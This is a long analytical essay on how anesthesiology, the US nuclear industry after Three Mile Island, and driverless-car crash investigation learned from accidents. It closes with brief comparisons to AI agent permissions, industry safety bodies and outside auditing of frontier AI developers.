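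In *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, Islam and Auerbach write that until the 1960s anesthesiologists relied on a blood pressure cuff, an electrocardiogram, a stethoscope and their own vigilance. None of these could measure oxygen. More monitors became available over the next two decades, but hospitals varied widely in which ones they used.

*Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990) covers 1,541 malpractice claims. The largest group, 522 claims, involved breathing problems, and in 85% of these the patient died or suffered brain damage. The most common breathing problem was too little air reaching the lungs (196 claims), followed by a breathing tube mistakenly placed in the esophagus (94) and difficulty inserting the tube (87).

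Nobody knew exactly how many patients anesthesia killed. In *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology*, an article from the 1980s, Ellison Pierce, an anesthesiologist at a Harvard hospital, wrote that the death rate was generally believed to be between one per 10,000 anesthetics and one per 4,000. With about 20 million anesthetics a year in the US, that meant 2,000 to 5,000 deaths annually. Even at the lower rate, a patient's risk of death per anesthetic was about 35 times a passenger's risk per airliner boarding in 1968–1977.

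### Cooper's interviews

A single hospital had too few deaths to reveal much of a pattern, so Jeffrey Cooper, a bioengineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, and his colleagues collected incidents of every severity. They adapted the critical-incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan had developed for the US Army Air Forces and which researchers had used to study aviation accidents. With this technique, interviewers ask experienced people to describe particular events that went wrong or nearly did, and researchers look for patterns across many accounts.

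For *Preventable anesthesia mishaps* (1978), Cooper's team collected 359 preventable incidents from 47 interviews with anesthesiologists at one teaching hospital. The incidents ranged from a faulty laryngoscope (the instrument used to see into the throat) to a disconnected hose that led to a death. The team excluded incidents that might not have been preventable. It recorded 23 kinds of detail about the incidents and used a computer to look for trends.

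Human error accounted for 82% of the incidents and equipment failure for 14%. Disconnected breathing circuits were the most common problem, followed by accidental changes in gas flow and mixed-up syringes. Cooper's team found that poorly designed equipment had contributed to many kinds of human error, so the 82% figure is a poor reason to blame anesthesiologists. Inexperience, unfamiliar machines, poor communication, haste and distraction also contributed. An engineer can redesign a knob that people often confuse with another, but telling people to be more careful will probably achieve little.

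Like pilots' reports to NASA, the interviews could show what kinds of error people made but not how often they made them. Each anesthesiologist recalled between two and 27 events, an unknown fraction of all those they had experienced. Results from one hospital also might not apply to another. In early data from a second hospital, most kinds of incident looked similar, but handovers between anesthetists caused as many incidents as they uncovered.

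### Malpractice premiums

In April 1982 the ABC television program *20/20* told viewers that 6,000 patients would die or suffer brain damage from anesthesia that year. Eichhorn (2010) recounts in *The APSF at 25* that one patient on the program was in a coma because the anesthesiologist had turned off the oxygen instead of the nitrous oxide at the end of an operation.

According to Stoelting, in *APSF History*, anesthesiologists made up 3% of physicians and generated 3% of malpractice claims, but their claims accounted for 12% of the money that liability insurers paid out. Their insurance premiums were often two to three times those of other doctors. Pierce, who became president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists in October 1983, focused on making anesthesia safer rather than on lobbying for limits on lawsuits. Pierce argued that this would solve both the safety problem and the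 financial one, and persuaded the society to create a committee on patient safety.

After a 1984 international meeting in Boston on preventable deaths, Pierce, Cooper and others founded the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) in 1985. Its board included anesthesiologists, nurse anesthetists, insurers, government regulators and equipment makers. The foundation paid for research and mailed the first issue of its newsletter to 45,000 people. Two of its first four officers were chief executives of equipment companies, Ohmeda and Puritan Bennett, and the foundation soon used the newsletter to campaign for new monitors in every operating room. The companies could improve their machines faster from inside the foundation, but they also stood to profit from some of its advice.

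Insurance probably gave anesthesiologists a stronger incentive to improve safety than it gives airlines, whose insurers bear most of the direct cost of a crash. Even anesthesiologists who had never had an accident paid high premiums every year, partly because of others' mistakes. One careful doctor could do little alone to lower those premiums, so the profession had a reason to make everyone more careful. This may help explain why the reforms came largely through its national society.

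Lawsuits also supplied evidence. In the mid-1980s the society began its Closed Claims Study, in which anesthesiologists review insurers' files on closed claims. In *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps*, reviewers of 1,175 claims judged that more monitoring could have prevented some of the mishaps, and that a pulse oximeter and a carbon dioxide monitor used together might have prevented 93% of those. The reviewers knew how each case had ended, which makes a missed warning look more obvious than it was. Claims are also a biased sample of injuries, and the files do not show how many anesthetics went well.

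### Standards, monitors and connectors

Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987) recall in *From the Literature* that Harvard's malpractice insurer asked whether major anesthesia accidents were preventable. A committee chaired by John Eichhorn studied the accidents and wrote minimum monitoring rules, which became mandatory at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals in mid-1985. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) notes that the committee expected resistance but met none.

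The rules required a qualified anesthetist to stay in the room throughout, monitor the electrocardiogram and check the patient's breathing, according to *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care* (Gaba, 2000). The national society adopted an expanded version in 1986. Its standards are voluntary, but virtually all US anesthesiologists follow them, and they have become the accepted standard of care. Later revisions required pulse oximetry for every anesthetic and carbon dioxide monitoring during general anesthesia.

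A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that shines red and infrared light through the skin. Blood carrying oxygen absorbs the two kinds of light differently from blood without it, so the device can estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It can detect a shortage before the patient's skin turns blue.

Capnography measures the carbon dioxide in the gas a patient breathes out. The stomach produces almost none, so a breathing tube misplaced in the esophagus gives a flat reading after a few breaths. A disconnected hose also removes the signal. The capnograph often warns of these problems before the oximeter does, because a patient who has been breathing pure oxygen has a reserve that can keep the oximeter's reading normal for minutes. But the capnograph cannot reliably show that the machine is delivering the wrong gas, so anesthesiologists use both devices.

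Engineers made other errors physically difficult. Oxygen and nitrous oxide hoses have different connectors, so neither fits the other's socket. Modern anesthetic machines also link the two gas controls so that the mixture always contains enough oxygen. In *Improving patient safety in medicine*, Haller ranks safety measures from most to least effective: removing the hazard, building in safeguards, adding warnings, training people, and giving them protective equipment. By this ranking, incompatible connectors are better than an alarm because they work even if nobody is paying attention.

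*Patient Injuries from Anesthesia Gas Delivery* summarizes an earlier review of 72 claims involving gas delivery equipment, which found death or permanent brain damage in 76% of them. Such claims fell to 1% of anesthesia claims in the 2000s. The decline fits the changes engineers made, but the share would also fall if patients brought more claims of other kinds.

### Before and after the Harvard standards

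Eichhorn compared accidents before and after the Harvard standards. As Islam and Auerbach report, he searched an insurer's records of more than a million anesthetics at the nine hospitals from 1976 to 1988. He found 11 major accidents that anesthesia alone had caused, eight of which involved a preventable failure to ventilate the patient or supply enough oxygen. Only one of the 11 happened after the hospitals adopted the standards.

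The difference was not statistically significant. Judging by the dates, about a quarter of the anesthetics were given under the new standards. If the standards had made no difference, there would still have been about a 20% chance that no more than one of the 11 accidents would occur under them. Eichhorn had led the committee that wrote the standards and had a reason to hope they worked. Drugs, training and equipment were improving at the same time, so even a clear fall in accidents would not have shown how much the standards contributed.

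A randomized trial can separate the effect of one change from the effects of others. Researchers in Denmark randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to be monitored with a pulse oximeter or not. Staff diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often in the group with oximeters, but the groups did not differ in deaths in the hospital or complications after surgery.

This result is good evidence against a large effect on ordinary complications. Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014), in *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*, considered the available trials large enough to detect a reduction in complications. They also noted that the trials took place in developed countries with high standards of care, so oximeters might do more good elsewhere.

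But the Danish trial was far too small to show whether oximeters prevent rare deaths. If anesthesia killed one patient in 10,000, the researchers could have expected about one such death among the patients without oximeters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to one in 20,000, they would have needed about 940,000 patients, even if they could identify every death that anesthesia caused.

### Lagasse's challenge

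*To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine, popularized the claim that anesthesia deaths had fallen from two per 10,000 anesthetics to one per 200,000–300,000, as quoted in *Patient Safety It's in Our Heritage*. That would be a 40- to 60-fold fall. The APSF claims a much smaller improvement, a 10- to 20-fold reduction in deaths and severe injuries, and only for healthy patients having routine anesthetics.

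In *Anesthesia safety* (2002), Robert Lagasse, an anesthesiologist in New York, looked for evidence behind the famous figure. He found that the source cited in *To Err Is Human* did not identify the studies it relied on. Of the 23 published death rates he reviewed, only one was as low as one in 200,000. That rate, which appears to come from Eichhorn's Harvard data, covered only fairly healthy patients and counted only deaths during surgery that anesthesia alone had caused. The higher rates from earlier decades often included sicker patients and deaths in which anesthesia was one of several causes.

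Lagasse then collected records of 184,472 anesthetics from two hospital networks between 1992 and 1999. The records showed how much the death rate depends on what researchers count.

| Deaths counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths during a procedure or in the next two days | 347 | 1 in 532 |
| Deaths to which an anesthetist's error contributed | 14 | 1 in 13,177 |
| Deaths to which the error made a major contribution | 4 | 1 in 46,118 |
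| The same, among patients who were healthy or had mild disease | 1 | 1 in 126,711 |

Someone who compared an old rate of the second kind with a new rate of the fourth kind would see almost a tenfold improvement even if nothing had changed. Lagasse concluded death rates had been fairly stable in recent decades and that there was too little evidence of a dramatic fall.

Anesthesia may have become safer even where the death rate stayed stable, because surgeons had begun to operate on more old and very ill patients. Most of the rates Lagasse reviewed did not adjust for this. In Haller's longer series, the rate fell from about one death per 1,560–3,966 anesthetics in the late 1950s to about one per 249,000 in 2005. Haller acknowledges that the definitions differ, and that some studies counted deaths within 24 hours and others within 30 days. But the drop is so large that definitions seem unlikely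 to explain all of it.

Estimates from Brazil are similarly uncertain. *Perioperative and anesthesia-related cardiac arrest and mortality rates in Brazil* reports that anesthesia-related deaths fell from 1.75 per 10,000 before 1990 to 0.67 afterward. The fall was not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with either a large improvement or none.

### How much credit the reforms deserve

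Anesthesia very probably became safer, and the reforms probably helped, but we cannot tell from the studies how many lives the reforms saved. There is strong evidence that clinicians detect low oxygen much more often with an oximeter than without one, and a connector that fits only one gas physically prevents staff from attaching the wrong supply. The evidence that monitoring prevents deaths comes mainly from reviewers' judgments about old claims and from comparisons over time. Islam and Auerbach note that some experts give as much credit to better drugs, knowledge and training as to monitoring standards.

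Stoelting argues that demanding proof first can delay useful technology. The argument is reasonable when a measure is cheap, works in a clear way and guards against a disaster too rare for a trial to detect. Hospitals would have had to leave hundreds of thousands of patients without oximeters to test whether the devices prevent such disasters.

But even a measure that seems obviously safer, such as adding monitors, can have drawbacks. People who hear many useless alarms may start to ignore the useful ones. Islam and Auerbach cite a study of intensive care in which an alarm sounded every 37 minutes, and staff changed nothing in response to 72% of the alarms.

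Anesthesiologists also haven't solved every problem they identified early on. In *The Anesthesia Patient Foundation at 40 Years*, Eichhorn (2025) lists medication errors, including swapped syringes, as probably the most prominent recurring issue. Cooper's team had found syringe swaps among the most common mistakes in 1978, and better labels still rely on someone reading them. Accidents with the wrong gas have also recurred.

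### Hospitals as a whole

*To Err Is Human* estimated that medical errors killed up to 98,000 people a year in US hospitals. Researchers had extrapolated the figure from samples of patient records, and deciding whether an error caused a very ill patient's death requires judgment. Hospitals and governments still began large safety programs in response to the report.

About ten years later, a study of hospitals in North Carolina found that medical care had harmed 18.1% of patients. Haller cites it as evidence that harm remained common and that some safety programs did not work. The figure includes many injuries that were not fatal or preventable, so it can't be compared with the earlier estimate of deaths. Still, the study gives no evidence of an improvement like the one anesthesiologists claimed.

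Hospitals widely adopted several methods from aviation, including reporting errors without punishment, teamwork training and surveys of staff attitudes, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. *The problem with incident reporting*, a 2016 article by Carl Macrae, who also wrote *Close Calls*, argued that hospitals had concentrated on collecting reports and neglected the investigations that make reports useful. Hospitals encouraged staff to report almost anything, and managers sometimes treated the number of reports as a measure of safety.

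Reporting a wrong dose does little for other patients if nobody finds out why it happened or changes the pump. Similarly, the FAA's records of close encounters near Washington did not prevent a collision. Cooper's team had only 359 incidents from one hospital, but it looked for their causes, and people who could change equipment and practice took notice.

### Why one specialty learned faster

An anesthesiologist has a narrow task compared with a hospital as a whole, which is to keep one patient unconscious, breathing and stable during an operation. Problems usually appear within minutes, while the anesthesiologist is still there and can connect them with what just happened. By contrast, a patient who catches an infection in the hospital may not become ill until days later, after many people have provided care.

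The equipment was also fairly uniform. In the late 1980s two major manufacturers made anesthetic machines, according to Eichhorn, so a change to a few designs could reach many operating rooms. Anesthesiologists were also largely in charge of anesthesia, so they could write standards for their own work without first getting agreement from surgeons, pharmacists and ward nurses.

Other specialties find this harder. Haller notes that many doctors dislike detailed guidelines as "cook-book" medicine, while much hospital work follows no standard process. Poor teamwork and communication contribute to between 43% and 65% of the most serious events in operating rooms, such as surgery on the wrong side of the body, and no single device can prevent most of these events.

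Anesthesiologists also had a stronger reason to accept new rules. Gaba points out that anesthesia can be dangerous but has no therapeutic benefit of its own. An anesthesiologist therefore gains little by taking an extra risk, while a surgeon can justify a risky operation because it may cure the patient.

Some narrow uses of AI share most of these conditions. Software that adjusts a ventilator has one task, its mistakes soon show up in the patient's readings, and trained staff are present. Hospitals could study its failures much as Cooper's team studied disconnected hoses. Software that looks for tumors in scans also has a narrow task and one profession in charge, but a missed tumor may not become apparent for months or years. Hospitals can learn from those misses only if they follow patients and compare later diagnoses with the original scans.

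A coding agent gets an immediate signal when its program crashes, but not when it leaves an undiscovered security hole. A general-purpose chatbot lacks nearly all of these conditions. A fix can reach its users quickly, but no single profession supervises all its uses, and a user who gets bad legal or medical advice may never trace the harm to that advice.

Developers can still use the idea behind the gas connector. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete the records, whatever mistake it makes. Such limits are easiest to set for narrow tasks. An operating room never needs nitrous oxide from its oxygen hose, but someone using a general-purpose agent may want it to read a file one day and delete it the next.

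## Three Mile Island: an industry that polices itself

US nuclear power companies were already inspecting one another's plants when anesthesiologists wrote safety standards for their own profession in the mid-1980s. The companies started after an accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, wrecked a reactor in March 1979 but released little radiation. The industry could not risk learning from a series of meltdowns, so it had to learn from smaller failures and make sure the staff at every plant heard about them.

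### A valve that stuck open

In a reactor of this type, high-pressure water flows past the nuclear fuel and carries its heat to steam generators. There the heat boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives a turbine. Radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so the fuel still needs cooling.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes how the accident unfolded. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the water around the fuel, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam.

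A control room light showed that the valve no longer had the electric power that opened it, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, reports that the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. More than a third of the cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes.

The operators had no gauge for the water level around the fuel. They relied on the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that controls the pressure, because a high level there normally meant that water covered the fuel. But the open valve was at the top of the pressurizer, and steam forming elsewhere pushed water into the tank, so its level rose while the system as a whole was emptying. The operators worried that the pressurizer would fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. They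 also turned off the main circulation pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The fuel overheated and partly melted.

Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant. The roughly two million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem each, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission, cited a projection of 0.7 eventual cancer deaths. An average of 0.7 deaths implies about a 50% chance (e^−0.7) of no deaths at all. Nobody could detect even ten extra deaths among the 325,000 cancer deaths expected nearby from other causes. The commission concluded that the main health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress.

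The presidential commission that investigated the accident agreed with other investigators that it would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But the commission did not think this explained much. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, with no way to silence the unimportant ones. Engineers had studied the sudden break of a huge pipe, which automatic equipment has to handle, but had paid much less attention to small leaks, where the outcome depends on people. The operators' training and written procedures had the same gap.

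### The warning from Davis-Besse

Operators at another plant had already made this mistake. On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply to its steam generators, and its relief valve stuck open. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Mike Derivan recalls that he was the shift supervisor that day and that the event began almost identically to Three Mile Island. The water level in the pressurizer rose there too, and the operators turned off the emergency cooling.

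Davis-Besse escaped serious damage. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied the reactors at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, and one of its senior engineers saw that the outcome could have been much worse. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the engineer wrote a memo urging the company to give operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed. The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC had also disregarded warnings.

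The warning before Three Mile Island stayed inside the manufacturer, much as the 1974 warning about the approach to Dulles had stayed inside one airline. The manufacturer could have written to its customers across the country. The commission called the problem a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised safety issues and sometimes studied them, but nobody followed them through until the operators knew what to do.

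### Learning from precursors

Nuclear engineers call a near miss like the one at Davis-Besse a precursor. Aviation could learn from crashes as well as precursors, but the nuclear industry had to learn almost entirely from precursors, because even an accident that killed nobody had cost an estimated $1 billion to $2 billion and reduced trust in every other plant. Downer, too, doubts that the public would tolerate repeated meltdowns.

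The Kemeny Commission also asked what would have happened if one more thing had gone wrong. It calculated that the containment building and the rock beneath it would probably have held in most of the radioactivity even after a full meltdown. But these calculations were at the limits of engineering knowledge, and the commission decided that the accident had "already gone too far to make it tolerable", whatever might have followed.

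The NRC still runs an Accident Sequence Precursor Program (NRC, *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, 2026). For each event, analysts estimate the probability that it would have damaged the reactor core, given what had already failed. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the reactor-years of operation gives an estimate of the accident rate, even if no accident has happened. Suppose plants had five such events in 500 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage. The expected number of accidents is then 0.005, or one per 100,000 reactor-years.

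The estimate is only as accurate as the analysts' knowledge of what can happen next. In 1977, analysts who assumed that operators would leave the emergency cooling on would have judged the Davis-Besse event much less dangerous than it was.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The Kemeny Commission wanted a stricter regulator, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". In December 1979, two months after the commission's report, the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a US nuclear plant has belonged to it ever since, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Its board consists mainly of chief executives from these companies.

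The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO after the 2010 spill as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third came from other power companies for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks at the plant, where it also watched operators handle emergencies in a simulator. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire experts whom a government agency might not be able to afford.

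Each plant received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% received a 1, and 10–15% received a 3 or 4. At a yearly conference, INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and told them every plant's grade. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

INPO also shares lessons from individual plants with all the others, without naming the plant. For serious events, it issues recommendations and later checks whether each plant has carried them out, the step that was missing after the 1977 event at Davis-Besse.

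Insurance adds financial pressure. The companies insure their plants against damage through an insurer they own together. Its staff may look at INPO's ratings, and plants with better ratings pay lower premiums. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, which no company has ever tried to do.

### Hostages of each other

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, is the standard account of why the companies accepted this. People in the industry told Rees that before Three Mile Island each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". The companies learned from the accident that a badly run plant in one state could ruin a well-run company in another, because the public and the regulator would react against nuclear power as a whole.

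Suppose each of 26 companies has a 1% chance per year of an accident bad enough to close the entire industry. A company that makes its own plants perfectly safe still has about a 22% chance each year of being shut down by an accident at one of the other 25. It therefore has good reason to care how the others run their plants, and even to lend them staff.

Power companies could also help each other's plants run better without losing sales, because companies in different regions mostly had their own customers. INPO said in 2007 that its members had continued to share safety information after deregulation brought more competition, although they kept some cost and marketing data private.

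According to industry slides published by the think tank CSIS, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and senior executives then reviewed it and gave it more authority.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's hardest case was Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a confidential letter to the company's board in January 1988. Austin (1988), a senior executive at Philadelphia Electric, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

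INPO had warned the company about declining performance in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant a 5, and Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". When operators mishandled the reactor's control rods in March 1986, Pate complained that nobody had trained them on similar events at other plants. The grade improved to 4 that autumn. The company then assigned six engineers from General Electric to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented the engineers, who complained to the company without result and then went to the NRC.

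In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators at a Philadelphia Electric Company plant had sometimes left the control room area unattended and sometimes slept on duty (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). On March 31 it ordered the plant to shut down. The company's interviews later produced reports of video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

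INPO then formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on recovery. The panel and INPO both told the company's leaders that the fault lay largely with them, not just with the operators. In September 1987 the plant got another 5. In his letter, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and asked the company to give copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives lost their jobs. When the NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989, the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

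Pate's chronology suggests that INPO had less power in this episode than the Deepwater Horizon commission claims. The commission presents the episode as proof of INPO's power and credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown. But INPO recognized the problem more than two years before the shutdown and could not get the company to fix it, and the plant ran for almost 15 months after its first rating of 5. The contractors, not INPO, told the NRC about the sleeping operators, and only the NRC could close the plant. INPO had much more influence afterwards, when the company needed other people's approval to reopen.

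### Safer plants, uncertain credit

US nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. INPO's figures compare a typical plant in the early 1980s with the industry in 2007.

| | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum output produced | 63% | Above 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per year | 6 | 0 at most plants |
| Radiation dose to workers and rate of industrial accidents | High | Lower by a factor of seven |

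It is hard to say how much of this was INPO's doing, because every operator joined and there are no plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC was also becoming stricter. It stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and demanded better training, instruments and equipment. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives much of the credit to regulation and to the protest movements that had learned to find faults in particular plants.

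The companies also had a commercial motive to improve. A plant that produces 91% of its maximum output instead of 63% sells 44% more electricity, and each emergency shutdown interrupts sales. INPO very likely helped, since it spread good practice quickly and embarrassed executives whose plants did badly. But the figures could have improved without it, though perhaps more slowly.

INPO's critics object most to its secrecy. It keeps grades and reports private so that people at the plants will speak openly, so residents near a plant cannot find out its grade. INPO does tell the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial, and has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants too leniently.

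Strong evidence for that criticism emerged in 2002, again at Davis-Besse. Workers found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC had rated the plant in its top category just beforehand, as StoneTurn (2011) pointed out in a report for a federal commission on nuclear waste. The NRC's inspector general found that the cost of a shutdown could influence the agency's staff.

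INPO called the discovery a "defining moment" and made recommendations that every US plant carried out. But reactors of this kind had been leaking acidic water since the early 1980s, and INPO did not begin special inspections for the resulting corrosion until 2003. StoneTurn argued that the NRC relied too much on counts of past events. By then a reactor had an unplanned shutdown only about once every three years, too rarely to show which plants were getting worse. Corrosion can also advance for years without causing any event that would count as a precursor, so plants have to be inspected for it.

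### AI companies' promises

The closest AI counterpart to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It supports research, publishes recommended practices and helps its members share safety information. It does not inspect or grade its members.

Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and dozens of other companies announced another voluntary safety alliance after the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach of 2026. The consumer group Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* responded that such initiatives cannot replace government oversight. INPO's history supports that view but also suggests that an industry body can do useful work alongside a regulator.

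The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September 2026, goes further. Under it, leading AI companies promised to hire outside auditors, who could do some of the work of INPO's inspectors.

How much an auditor can find depends on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and public products. When developers allow more access, they can strongly influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from the best of current practice at the first to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company at the fourth. Nobody yet knows how to do audits at the top two levels. The paper recommends that the leading developers aim for the second level in the near term, which would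 give auditors more access to private information and have them rely less on what the company tells them.

### Whether INPO's supports exist for AI

James Ellis, a former president of INPO, attributes its success to the involvement of chief executives, a focus on nuclear safety, industry support, accountability and independence. The Peach Bottom case suggests that success also depends on a regulator that can close a plant. William Reilly, co-chair of the Deepwater Horizon commission, wanted an oil industry version of INPO "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). As an example of the voluntary approach failing, his commission cited a program the Securities and Exchange Commission began in 2004, which let large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it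 four years later as "fundamentally flawed". Frontier AI in the US has no regulator like the NRC that stations inspectors at each company and runs a licensing system designed for safety.

A disaster that turned the public or governments against all advanced AI would hurt every developer, as Three Mile Island hurt every nuclear power company. But a smaller failure can benefit competitors, because customers can switch to them. AI companies therefore share an interest in preventing the worst accidents but have much less reason to help a rival with ordinary faults.

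Competition also makes INPO's inspections hard to copy in AI. Power companies let employees of other power companies into their control rooms for two weeks. An AI developer is unlikely to let a rival's engineers study its training methods, and cooperation between competitors can raise antitrust problems. The Deepwater Horizon commission expected similar trouble in oil drilling, where companies guard their technology more closely than nuclear operators do. Professional auditors bound by confidentiality are a reasonable substitute, but INPO's visitors also take what they learn back to their own plants, which auditors could not do.

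Access should be easier to arrange than in the oil industry, because there are only a few frontier developers and they control their own models. But a reactor changes little between inspections two years apart, while an AI model may change several times a year. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend occasional deep reviews of how a company is run, new reviews after major releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring in between.

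They would also like to find ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine, and to have a separate body check the auditors' work. Who receives the results also matters. Philadelphia Electric's managers spent years dismissing INPO's private criticism, so Pate eventually wrote to the board and asked that copies go to the insurer, the co-owners and the NRC. An AI auditor could not do this if its contract allowed it to report only to management.

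## Driverless cars: crash investigation applied to machine learning

Nuclear meltdowns are too harmful to rely on for lessons, but a car crash seldom kills more than a few people. This makes driverless cars the AI technology that investigators can treat most like aircraft. The cars also rely on machine learning, which means that engineers train much of the software on examples, such as images of cyclists, instead of writing a rule for everything the car might encounter.

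### Tempe, second by second

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber gave investigators the data from the car's sensors, software and cameras, so they could reconstruct both what the software had predicted and what the car did. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

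| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8–2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
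| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph, and braked after it.

The software detected the woman early but never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions, but ignored those positions whenever the class changed. It therefore treated the woman, who was walking steadily across the road, as a series of new objects, most of which seemed to be standing still. Uber also had not designed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

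A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would probably still have been enough to avoid the crash. The car was then about 160 feet away, and braking within the limits Uber had set would have stopped it in about 140 feet.

Machine learning was only part of this failure. A trained classifier will sometimes give an unusual object several different labels in a row, but discarding the object's history each time the label changed was an ordinary design decision. Investigators could identify that decision, and Uber could reverse it. If the whole fault had been in the learned part of the software, investigators could have seen the wrong labels but not explained them.

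### The missing safeguards

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they made the software wait one second, without alerting the operator, before responding to an emergency. If the car could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the speed of impact.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but this was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

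The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Uber had used two people per car until the fall of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but managers seldom watched the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

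The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It made six recommendations. Two asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, to require safety assessments from every company testing driverless cars and to judge whether their plans were adequate. Companies had been submitting these assessments voluntarily. Two more asked Arizona to require companies to apply to test these cars and to have experts review the applications. The fifth asked an association of state motor vehicle agencies to encourage other states to do the same, and the last asked Uber to finish building a safety management system.

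Uber had already changed its software to keep an object's history and brake immediately, left Volvo's own braking system on, and put a second person back in each car. It then reran the crash in simulation, much as engineers at Farnborough had reproduced the Comet's flights in a water tank. In the simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, and the car avoided the woman. This is good evidence that Uber had corrected the known fault, but weaker evidence that the software would prevent kinds of crashes that hadn't happened yet.

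Pennsylvania told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced its 2018 guidance on testing, and all six developers testing there put two operators in each car. But Arizona had changed nothing by the time of the NTSB's report, so other companies could still test there as Uber had.

### Macrae's tin kickers

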